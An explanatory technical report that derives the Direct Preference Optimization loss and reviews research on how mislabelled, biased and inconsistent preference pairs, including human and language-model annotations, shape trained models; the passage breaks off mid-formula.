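# How noisy, biased and inconsistent preference data shape models trained with Direct Preference Optimization

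## How DPO turns marked pairs of answers into a trained model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the same kind of classification loss used to train a spam filter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and often unstable procedure that trains a scoring model on human judgements and then trains the language model to earn high scores.

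The DPO loss has no term for whether a mark is correct, so mistaken, biased or inconsistent marks enter training in the same way as good ones. Annotators misread answers, people and judging models both tend to reward length or polish over substance, and two careful annotators can want different things. How much harm this does depends on the data and on the mathematics of the loss.

### Preference pairs and who marks them

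A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The labels record only which answer was preferred, so both answers may be correct or both may be wrong.

Paid annotators make many of these comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes contracts in which a supplier delivers marked pairs in weekly batches. A smaller contract costs about half a million dollars, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Users also mark pairs when a chat product asks them to choose between two answers. In Lambert's example from ChatGPT, the two answers had nearly the same content, so his click would have carried little information. Instead of people, most popular DPO datasets now use a strong language model to rate answers that other models wrote.

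Some pairs can be marked without a judge. In mathematics, a correct solution can serve as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took all their chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and all their rejected answers from one in the same family with 0.6 billion. The mark in such a pair records which model wrote the answer, and the developers trust that the larger model's answer is usually better.

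Whoever marks the answers, much of the information in their judgments never reaches the training loss. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the researchers then kept only which answer was preferred. Standard DPO also uses only this binary label, so it treats an overwhelming win and a near tie the same way.

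Three datasets recur in the research. Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") contains general conversations with an AI assistant, in which human annotators ranked the replies. Reddit TL;DR contains Reddit posts, each with several short summaries that human evaluators judged for quality and informativeness. UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset with AI-made marks, uses ratings from GPT-4 and pairs the top-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chosen answers in both human-marked sets are slightly longer than the rejected ones.

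DPO typically follows supervised fine-tuning, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes. A model fresh from pre-training tends to continue a user's question instead of answering it, so developers first train it further on next-token prediction, using prompts with good answers. They keep a frozen copy of this fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and DPO measures every change in probability against it.

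### From marks to a loss

Here x is the prompt, y is any answer, y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model being trained gives answer y the probability π(y | x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y | x). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the logarithm of π(y | x) is a sum with one term for each token in y.

The link between marks and probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

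P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a lead of 2 wins 88% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore already allows for some marks going to the worse answer, about one in eight at a lead of 2 and fewer than one in a hundred at a lead of 5. It doesn't account for an annotator who clicks at random, who would be wrong as often on easy pairs as on hard ones.

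RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The setting beta (β) fixes the size of the penalty, and the penalty itself is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

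In words, the best model takes the reference probabilities and multiplies them up wherever the reward is high. Z(x) rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can do, and this is where the idea behind DPO comes in. Solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that the two models can compute directly.

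The first term on the right, with the model in training in place of the ideal model π*, is the implicit reward: beta times the log of the trained model's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer:

m = β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

The DPO loss for the pair is then −log σ(m), and training minimises its average over the dataset. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a pair with a single fixed mark always pushes the margin wider, though the gradient with respect to the margin shrinks as the margin grows.

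Beta determines how far the two log-ratios must move apart to reach a given margin. For a margin of 2, they must move apart by 2/β, which is 4 at a beta of 0.5, 20 at 0.1 and 40 at 0.05, the three betas Park and colleagues used in their experiments. Smaller values of beta therefore allow more drift from the reference model.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the pair contains two explanations of about 100 tokens each. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −90 to the chosen explanation and −85 to the rejected one. Beta is 0.1.

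At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin is therefore also zero for every pair in the dataset, whether or not the pair was marked correctly.

Suppose training has moved the log-probability of the chosen answer to −80 and that of the rejected one to −95. The log-ratios are +10 and −10, the implicit rewards +1 and −1, and the margin is +2. The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^20, roughly 485 million. This large factor comes from small changes per token. If each answer has 100 tokens, each token of the chosen answer has become about 10% more likely on average, and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

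Training on other pairs could have pushed the model the opposite way, to −100 for the chosen answer and −75 for the rejected one, giving a margin of −2.

| Margin | Loss, −log σ(m) | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters θ. For one pair it is:

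∇L = −β · σ(−m) · ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, which is always between 0 and 1. Pairs that the model orders against their mark have a negative margin and get the most weight; in the table, the pair at −2 has about seven times the weight of the pair at +2. This is sensible with clean data, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong. But the weight depends only on how much the model disagrees with the mark. If the model has learned from the rest of the data that the first explanation is better, and an annotator swapped the two by accident, the swapped pair gets the heavy weight.

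The margin measures change since the reference model, so a positive margin does not mean that the model is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. If the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected explanations above moved to −88 and −86, the margin would be +0.3, but the rejected explanation would still be more likely.

The margin is also only a difference. If both answers had lost probability, with the chosen one falling to −95 and the rejected one to −110, the margin would again be +2 and the loss would be the same. Lambert reports that in practice DPO often lowers both probabilities and lowers the rejected one further. The lost probability has to go to some other answer, perhaps one that no pair in the dataset covers. Lambert adds that the exact effect is not well understood.

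### Training with a separate reward model

RLHF uses the same marks and nearly the same formula. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the preference pairs. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO combines these steps into one, and in its standard form the model learns only from answers already in the dataset, often written by other models. Much of the evidence on biased preferences comes from reward models, partly because a researcher can give one any text and get a score. Some of that evidence should carry over to DPO, since both methods fit Bradley–Terry to the same marks and a bias in the marks will bias either fit. RLHF can do further damage when the language model finds answers that the reward model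 scores too highly and then writes more and more of them. Standard DPO has no such search, and Park and colleagues considered it unclear in 2024 whether the problem would transfer. One reason to expect trouble anyway is that the implicit reward gives a number to every possible answer but is fitted only on the pairs, so no mark constrains the number for answers out of distribution, meaning those unlike anything in the data.

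### How widely developers use DPO

DPO spread quickly because it needs so few components. In 2024, Park and colleagues found that nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, used DPO in their training. The developers of Llama 3 and Tülu 3 used it that year, and the developers of Olmo 3 used it in late 2025.

In the newest published recipes, large-scale reinforcement learning has replaced DPO, often with a final step that merges several specialist models into one. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) outlines the training of leading open models from the first half of 2026, including GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and names no DPO stage for any of them. In the accompanying conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that most leading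 developers now include preferences in the reward of the reinforcement-learning stage. Lambert guesses that a cleaner recipe leaves less for DPO to fix, though he still expects it to work for teams that are starting to develop a recipe. OpenAI, which offered DPO to its customers, has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. Eligible existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization*.

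Lambert nevertheless writes in the September 2026 version of his textbook that DPO and its relatives are "still used extensively in leading models". This is hard to reconcile with the survey, unless he means slightly older models or closed ones whose training recipes are not public. The safest reading is that DPO remains a standard tool in open and academic work but is used less than before in frontier models. Defects in the marked pairs still matter for frontier models, because a reward model trained on preference pairs inherits them.

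### Three kinds of defect

Label noise means marks that are wrong by chance, as when an annotator means to pick the left-hand answer but clicks on the right-hand one. Systematic bias means marks that consistently favour a feature they are not meant to measure. For example, annotators who skim may choose the longer of two equally good answers. Inconsistency means marks that contradict one another. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because one annotator may prefer a blunt reply and another a gentle one.

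Noise, bias and inconsistency affect the loss differently. Randomly swapped marks push the model in scattered directions, so much of their effect should cancel with enough data. A bias pushes the model the same way in pair after pair, so the model learns it more reliably from more data of the same kind. Inconsistency conflicts with DPO's assumption that each answer has a single score. If the marks put answer A above B, B above C and C above A, no three scores can satisfy all of them.

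*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses other categories for problems of data quality: differences among annotators, pairs whose answers are too close to tell apart, and noise. It treats length bias separately, as a property of the model. The category of close pairs is useful because chance errors are most likely in them. But treating length bias as a property of the model makes it easy to forget that the bias may begin in the marks.

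Real datasets mix all of these, and counting doubtful marks does not separate them. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of the pairs. Slips, a shared taste for some irrelevant feature, honest differences of opinion and the reward model's own errors could each explain that much disagreement.

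## Where wrong and doubtful marks come from

We can use a reward model's scores to find doubtful marks, but someone has to read the pairs to learn why they are doubtful. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this for a sample of HH-RLHF in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, and their later position paper, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, also includes the study.

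### Re-marking 160 pairs from HH-RLHF

The researchers first sorted the whole dataset by how many of eight reward models agreed with each human mark. All eight had done well on RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Reward models that agreed with the mark | Helpful part | Harmless part | Whole dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
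| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

They drew 40 pairs from each of these four groups, half from the helpful part of the dataset and half from the harmless part. Three members of their laboratory, all familiar with HH-RLHF, marked every pair again. They could choose "chosen is better", "rejected is better", "both are good" or "both are bad", and wrote down their reasons. Like Anthropic's original annotators, they worked without a strict definition of "better".

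By majority vote, the rejected answer was better in a quarter of the sampled pairs, and both answers were bad in another quarter. These shares can't be applied to all of HH-RLHF, because pairs that no reward model supported make up 25% of the sample but only 7% of the dataset. The sample therefore probably contains many more reversed marks than a random draw would.

The researchers then used the annotators' notes to assign a cause to each doubtful pair. They did this separately for three groups: pairs whose mark went against every reward model and most annotators, pairs where most annotators said both responses were bad, and pairs on which the annotators disagreed with one another. The causes differ a great deal between these groups.

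| Cause | Models and annotators opposed the mark | Both answers bad | Annotators disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slip by the original annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for one criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

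### What went wrong in the pairs

Slips account for 64% of the marks that models and annotators both opposed, but for almost none of the disagreement among annotators. In one example, a user agrees that board games are a great idea for a date and asks what else might work. The chosen answer suggests board games again, while the rejected one offers dancing, hiking and cooking together. It's hard to see how anyone who had read both could prefer the chosen answer. The 64% may be a little high because the researchers also counted a pair as a slip when an annotator had left the notes blank, reasoning that obvious mistakes need no comment.

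In some pairs, neither reply is better. Both may explain how to cheat in an exam, or both may be off topic. An annotator who has to choose will pick at random or go by some minor detail. Anthropic's eight-point scale still forced a choice, because a scale with an even number of points has no midpoint. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option so that developers can discard such pairs.

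Annotators also apply different criteria. In one HH-RLHF comparison, a user asks about television for a three-year-old. One answer asks what the child already watches, and the other says that some people would advise against television altogether. One annotator may value the follow-up question and another the warning. In other cases, the laboratory's annotators disagree about whether answers should be short or detailed, and formal or casual. Requests for recommendations are even harder to judge. If one answer suggests shopping and the other a trip to the zoo, the better one depends on the user, whom the annotator doesn't know.

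Different thresholds were the most common cause of disagreement, at 37%. Annotators saw the same flaw but differed over how much it mattered. In one pair, neither answer gives useful advice on cooling down, but some annotators still liked the wording of one. The annotation form probably accounts for part of this 37%. An annotator who ticks "both are bad" and another who slightly prefers one answer count as disagreeing, but they might have chosen the same answer if the form had made them pick one.

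Annotators' accidental errors count as label noise, while lasting differences in criteria and thresholds count as inconsistency. When annotators must choose between two bad answers, they add noise if they pick at random and bias if they regularly choose by length or polish.

### Marks that may express no preference

All of this assumes that annotators have opinions, even if they sometimes click on the wrong answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They say learning from human feedback requires that a person has a preference about an answer, that the annotation task captures it, and that combining many people's marks recovers the true signal. Most research concerns the third condition, but they argue that the first two come before it and often fail.

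Their case rests on decades of survey research and psychology. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, people may choose option A over option B but score B higher when they rate the two separately. They also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

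Ghafouri and colleagues therefore rank marks by how much information they carry. A non-attitude carries none. A preference constructed on the spot carries some, but a change of wording may reverse it. Settled preferences carry the most. A mark can also reflect a failure of the task, as when the annotator misunderstands the rating scale. They accept that choices between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one usually express a real preference. They are concerned about requests that involve values or ambiguity, such as when an annotator must judge whether a reply about a politician is fair.

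One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their marks then measure different things even if each annotator is perfectly consistent, so having them repeat the marking would not reveal the problem.

The psychology is well established, but the evidence that it explains much of what is in preference datasets is weaker. The researchers tested two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, participants rated replies from language models they were conversing with, and in PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. Neither test uses a choice between two answers, which DPO needs. Someone who scores a reply 87 one day and 54 another might still prefer it to the same alternative both times.

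The researchers searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated near-identical material at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs. In the most striking case, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases. In the other 71, the person had rated different replies, nearly always to the same prompt, and it is not inconsistent to like one reply more than another.

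The same problem probably affects a robustness check in the paper's appendix, which uses a much larger pool of PRISM pairs. Scores differ by 15 points or more in about 55% of these pairs, compared with 20% in the main analysis. The rate is nearly the same for identical prompts as for loosely related ones. If people were rating the same thing inconsistently, identical prompts should produce closer scores. The flat rate suggests that most of the variation comes from something else, most likely the replies.

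Ghafouri and colleagues examined by hand 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were all identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They acknowledge that these shares can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because they selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the exchange. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so all 18 generic exchanges became non-attitudes almost by definition. Earlier turns of a conversation might also explain some of the inconsistency, because "You're welcome" can be a fine reply after good advice and an irritating one after bad advice.

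PluriHarms provides a cleaner test, in which the same annotators rated both versions of three pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different words. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. This is good evidence that wording alone can change a judgment, though it comes from only three pairs, and a single researcher decided they were equivalent.

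According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts the average harm rating by over 13 points and reverses the majority verdict for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In the appendix's simulated panels of five annotators, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Removing any half of the annotators would flip some close verdicts, so these counts should be compared with the number that change when a randomly chosen half votes.

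The researchers' measure of consistency also has a problem. They divided the spread of an annotator's ratings within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the spread of random sets of that person's ratings. An annotator who carefully separates mild from serious requests within a theme will therefore look inconsistent, while one who gives them all the same high score will look reliable. This might partly explain the finding that consistent annotators judge content more harshly. Still, most annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than in the random sets, which suggests that the ratings do have some structure.

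Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for these swings, because inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. The cause matters because better instructions or closer supervision might help a bored annotator, but instructions can't elicit an opinion the annotator doesn't have.

The argument is therefore sound as a warning, but the size of the problem in pairwise data is still unknown. To measure it, the researchers suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would cost $250 on a $5,000 annotation budget. Very few preference datasets contain such repeats, so the researchers had to use PRISM and PluriHarms.

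### Estimating how many marks are wrong

Nobody has a list of true marks to compare a dataset with, so researchers estimate the error rate indirectly. The oldest approach is to have two people mark the same pair. Suppose that one answer really is better and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

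If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, the estimated error rate e is about 15%, but this estimate depends entirely on the formula's assumptions. If both annotators always prefer the longer answer, they will agree every time, and the formula will give an error rate of zero despite their shared bias. The formula also counts honest disagreements as mistakes, so it will overestimate the error rate when annotators want different things from an answer.

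The three annotators in the HH-RLHF study agreed moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This figure can't be used in the formula above because the annotators chose among four options and the sample had a high share of disputed pairs.

A group of reward models can also take the place of the second annotator, as when Yeh and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF. This makes it practical to check a whole dataset. Some evidence suggests that the models' votes track human judgment, since the laboratory's annotators agreed with the original mark more often when more reward models supported it. But reward models have biases too, and they often learn them from the same sources. High-scoring reward models typically train on datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose marks come from GPT-4, so eight votes may be equivalent to far fewer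 than eight independent judgments.

Researchers can also use a dataset to check its own marks. They train a reward model on the marks and look for pairs in which it still scores the rejected answer higher. The chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's is called the reward gap, or the margin in a DPO-trained model. A negative gap means the mark conflicts with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Wang and colleagues, cited in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), found a significant proportion of negative gaps in a human-marked dataset and interpreted them as possible mistakes.

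A negative gap can have other causes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, point out that a pair may contain no feature the model has learned to reward, which leaves the gap near zero, or may reflect a preference that conflicts with the dominant one. If most annotators like detailed answers, a careful mark for a short answer can look like an error. The method can also miss real errors, because a model that trains on a wrong mark can learn it, which turns the gap positive. It can't detect a bias that every mark shares.

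The reward gap also has no natural cut-off below which a pair counts as wrong. In their comparison of cleaning methods, Yeh and Li treated the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the smallest gaps as wrong and reported whichever share gave the best results. This is a reasonable way to tune a method, but it doesn't estimate the error rate.

The claim that over 25% of HH-RLHF is noisy comes from the reward-model votes. It adds the 7.1% of pairs on which no model agreed with the human mark to the 18.7% on which one, two or three did. Many pairs in the second group are close. If all eight models chose at random, three or fewer would agree with the mark 36% of the time, however careful the original annotator had been, but none would agree in only one pair in 256. Reward models don't vote independently, so these odds are only a guide, but a unanimous vote against the mark is much stronger evidence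 of a mistake than a split one.

The researchers blamed clear slips for 64% of the marks in the unanimous group that their annotators also opposed. Even if the annotators had opposed every mark in the group, slips there would make up at most 4.6% of HH-RLHF. This rough estimate rests on a sample of 40 pairs and leaves out slips in the other groups. Still, it suggests that clear slips account for only a small part of the quarter of the data that might be called wrong, and much of the remaining 21% or so is better described as doubtful.

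Which part of HH-RLHF looks more reliable depends on the method used to check it. The harmless part looks much worse by reward-model votes, with 39% of its marks in the two low-support groups against 21% in the helpful part. But it looks more reliable than the helpful part when the measure is agreement among the laboratory's annotators. Yeh and colleagues suggest that this is because these annotators could agree that both answers were bad, an option that neither the reward models nor the original annotators had.

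### Language models as annotators

A language model doesn't get tired or click on the wrong side of the screen. If one model marks the whole dataset with one set of instructions, it also applies much the same criteria and thresholds throughout. This should remove most slips and much of the disagreement that Yeh and colleagues found among people. But the dataset then reflects a single standard and doesn't show that some people would have chosen differently. Pairs of bad answers also remain a problem, because even if a judge scores each answer separately and gives both a low score, the final mark doesn't record that.

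Judging models also have biases. They may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Yeh and Li presented the two answers to GPT-4o in random order. When the judge can't tell which answer is better and falls back on position, random order turns a systematic bias into label noise, but it doesn't make the judgment any better. Language models may also favour their own writing, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in work cited by Yeh and colleagues, and random order doesn't correct this. Some personal preferences cancel out among many human annotators, whereas a single judge applies the same preferences to every pair.

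To study where model-made marks fail, Xu and colleagues had a language model mark pairs from HH-RLHF and Reddit TL;DR, trained a reward model on those marks, and ranked the pairs by reward gap. The language model's marks mostly agreed with the human marks at the top of the ranking, where the gap was large and positive, but agreed less towards the bottom. The researchers report that new human marks for only 6–7% of the dataset were enough to match full human annotation, which suggests that the language model's errors were concentrated in a fairly small set of hard pairs.

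"Error" here means disagreement with the human mark. For HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues took as correct the same human marks that Yeh and colleagues had tested against reward models and found doubtful. When a person and a model disagreed about a pair, Xu and colleagues counted it as the model's error, while Yeh and colleagues suspected the person's mark. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a measured error rate for human or model annotators depends on which of them the researchers trusted.

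A developer who wants a general-purpose assistant may reasonably accept a judging model's mistakes on hard pairs in return for speed and consistency. Xu and colleagues are more concerned with companies that want a model to follow their own style or rules. The pairs a general judge gets wrong are often the ones that reflect those preferences, so these companies may still need their own staff to mark them.

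## What randomly swapped marks do to the model

When marks are swapped at random, every mark in the dataset is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the prompt and however different the two answers are. People make more errors when the two answers are close in quality, but much of the research on noisy marks uses random swaps because they are easy to add to a dataset. With unlimited data, random swaps weaken the preferences a model learns through DPO but don't reverse them. When each pair has only one mark, the model can also memorise individual mistakes.

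### Unlimited data

Let p be the probability that an annotator who makes no slips prefers answer A to answer B, and let ε be the flip rate. A recorded mark can favour A because the annotator preferred A and the mark survived, or because the annotator preferred B and a swap reversed the mark. The recorded preference is therefore:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, p′ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(m), the model's own probability that A wins, equals the recorded preference p′. The margin m that minimizes the loss is therefore the log-odds, log(p′ / (1 − p′)), which falls from 2.20 with clean marks to 1.05 with noisy ones. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for DPO and gives the matching result for reward models.

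Subtracting one half from each side shows why A stays ahead:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The factor 1 − 2ε is positive for any flip rate below 50%. At 50% the marks carry no information, and above 50% they train the model toward the opposite preference.

| True preference for A | Best margin, no swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
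| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Randomly swapped marks shrink the margin most when the preference is clear. With clean marks, the margin for an answer that nearly everyone prefers is about 11 times the margin for one that wins 60% of the time. Swapping 20% of the marks reduces that ratio to less than 6.

Even the smaller margins can change what the model writes. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 2.20 means training has multiplied the odds of A over B by about 3.5 billion relative to the reference model, and a margin of 1.05 means it has multiplied them by about 35,000. Unless the reference model strongly favoured B, A will be far more likely than B in both cases. This helps explain how DPO can work with quite noisy data.

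The formula treats each pair separately, which causes a small problem when several answers to one prompt appear in different pairs. Suppose A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, so A leads C by about 4.39. With 20% of marks swapped, the best margins become 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. The first two add up to about 2.09, not 1.34, so no set of scores can produce all three margins, and the trained model can only fit a compromise between them.

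### Where the pulls balance

If the true preference is certain (p = 1), clean marks have no best margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Swapped marks create one. Imagine that many people mark the same pair and 20% of the marks are swapped. Each correct mark pulls the margin up with weight σ(−m), and each swapped mark pulls it down with weight σ(m). The pulls balance when:

0.8 · σ(−m) = 0.2 · σ(m)

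There are a quarter as many swapped marks as correct ones, so their pulls cancel when each swapped mark pulls four times as hard as each correct one. The ratio of the two pulls, σ(m) / σ(−m), equals e^m, so they cancel at a margin of m = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Wang and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation. They trained on a single artificial pair for 5,000 steps, with 4,096 marks in each step. The fitted preference probability moved towards 0.8 with 20% of marks swapped and towards 0.6 with 40% swapped.

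By the same arithmetic, the influence of swapped marks grows during training. All marks have equal weight at the start, so the swapped 20% supply 20% of the total pull. They supply about 40% when the margin reaches 1, and half when it reaches 1.39.

### When each pair has only one mark

The balance depends on correct marks offsetting swapped ones, either on the same pair or on pairs that the model can't tell apart. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that developers often have only one binary label per pair, especially when people do the marking. Such a pair records a 100% preference for the marked answer, even if only 60% of annotators would have chosen it. The best margin for that pair alone is infinite, and it is in the wrong direction if the mark is wrong.

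Other pairs partly counteract a swapped pair. But if they have taught the model to prefer accurate explanations, a pair swapped to favour an inaccurate one gets a heavy gradient weight. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that wrongly marked pairs are likely to be among those that DPO updates on strongly.

Training can reduce the loss on the swapped pair by weakening the model's general preference for accuracy, but this raises the loss on all the correctly marked pairs. It can also change the probabilities of these two texts specifically, which has little effect on the loss on other pairs. Language models have enough parameters to do this, and most answers contain enough distinctive wording. Once the model has memorised the pair, almost nothing counteracts the wrong margin, and more training can keep widening it.

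A larger beta doesn't limit the margin either, because at any beta the log-ratios must move infinitely far to produce an infinite margin. In practice, the margin stops growing because training stops or the gradient becomes very small.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports extreme margins in DPO models trained on clear preferences between Chinese–English translations. For pairs of equally good translations, the models' implied preference was nearly always close to 0 or 1, although it should have been near 0.5. The margins on these pairs had a standard deviation of about 9, and a margin of 9 implies odds of roughly 8,000 to 1.

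The training loss can also reveal memorisation. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on 5,240 human-marked pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They swapped no marks in this run, and the average loss fell to 0.031. If 20% of marks were unpredictable errors, a model that learned only general patterns could not get its loss below 0.50. For such a model to reach 0.031, the error rate could be only about 0.5%. Visitors to a public website surely make more mistakes than one in 200, so the model must have memorised many individual marks.

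### When memorisation begins

How much of this happens in an ordinary DPO run depends on whether the model learns general patterns before individual errors. Work on other kinds of training suggests that it usually does. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), early experiments showed that neural networks can memorise a whole dataset of random labels, and later ones found that networks tend to learn simple patterns from clean examples first.

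*Reason to Rote* (2025) examines language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabelled training examples. They memorised the wrong sums later, but remained nearly perfect on new problems. Memorisation was more harmful in the small networks studied in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026). Their accuracy on clean test data peaked between epochs 3 and 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), before memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and then declined.

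*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), however, reports that networks learned wrong labels faster than correct ones when every training step used the full dataset. It suggests this happens because wrongly labelled examples can produce a larger training signal. This resembles the heavy weight that DPO gives to swapped pairs.

None of these experiments used preference pairs. DPO runs often last only one to three epochs, which may be too short for much memorisation, although the loss of 0.031 came from a run of only two or three epochs. How soon a model memorises probably depends on the learning rate and on how distinctive the answers are, so a safe number of epochs for one dataset may be too many for another.

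Swapped pairs are also hard to identify once training is under way. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tested a detector on data with 20% of marks swapped. The detector ranked a random swapped pair as more suspicious than a random unmodified one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found that most of the pairs in the most suspicious fifth were clean.

Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers a detector that knows the true margin of every pair but sees only one mark for each. If each mark has a 50% chance of being swapped, the detector's chance of misjudging a pair with a true margin of d is still 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 12% at a margin of 2. It makes these errors because a mark against the better answer could be either a swap or a genuine preference for the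 worse answer, which Bradley–Terry allows for. Finding every swap with near certainty requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 60,000 pairs that logarithm is about 11, and at a margin of 11 the better answer wins more than 99.99% of the time.

### Why well-separated data tolerates more swaps

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how well a model trained on noisy marks orders new pairs. They use two noise models. In the mislabelled model, each mark flips with probability ε. In the uncertain model, the chance of a correct mark depends on the true difference in reward between the answers:

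P(correct mark) = σ( (r*(y⁺) − r*(y⁻)) / ω )

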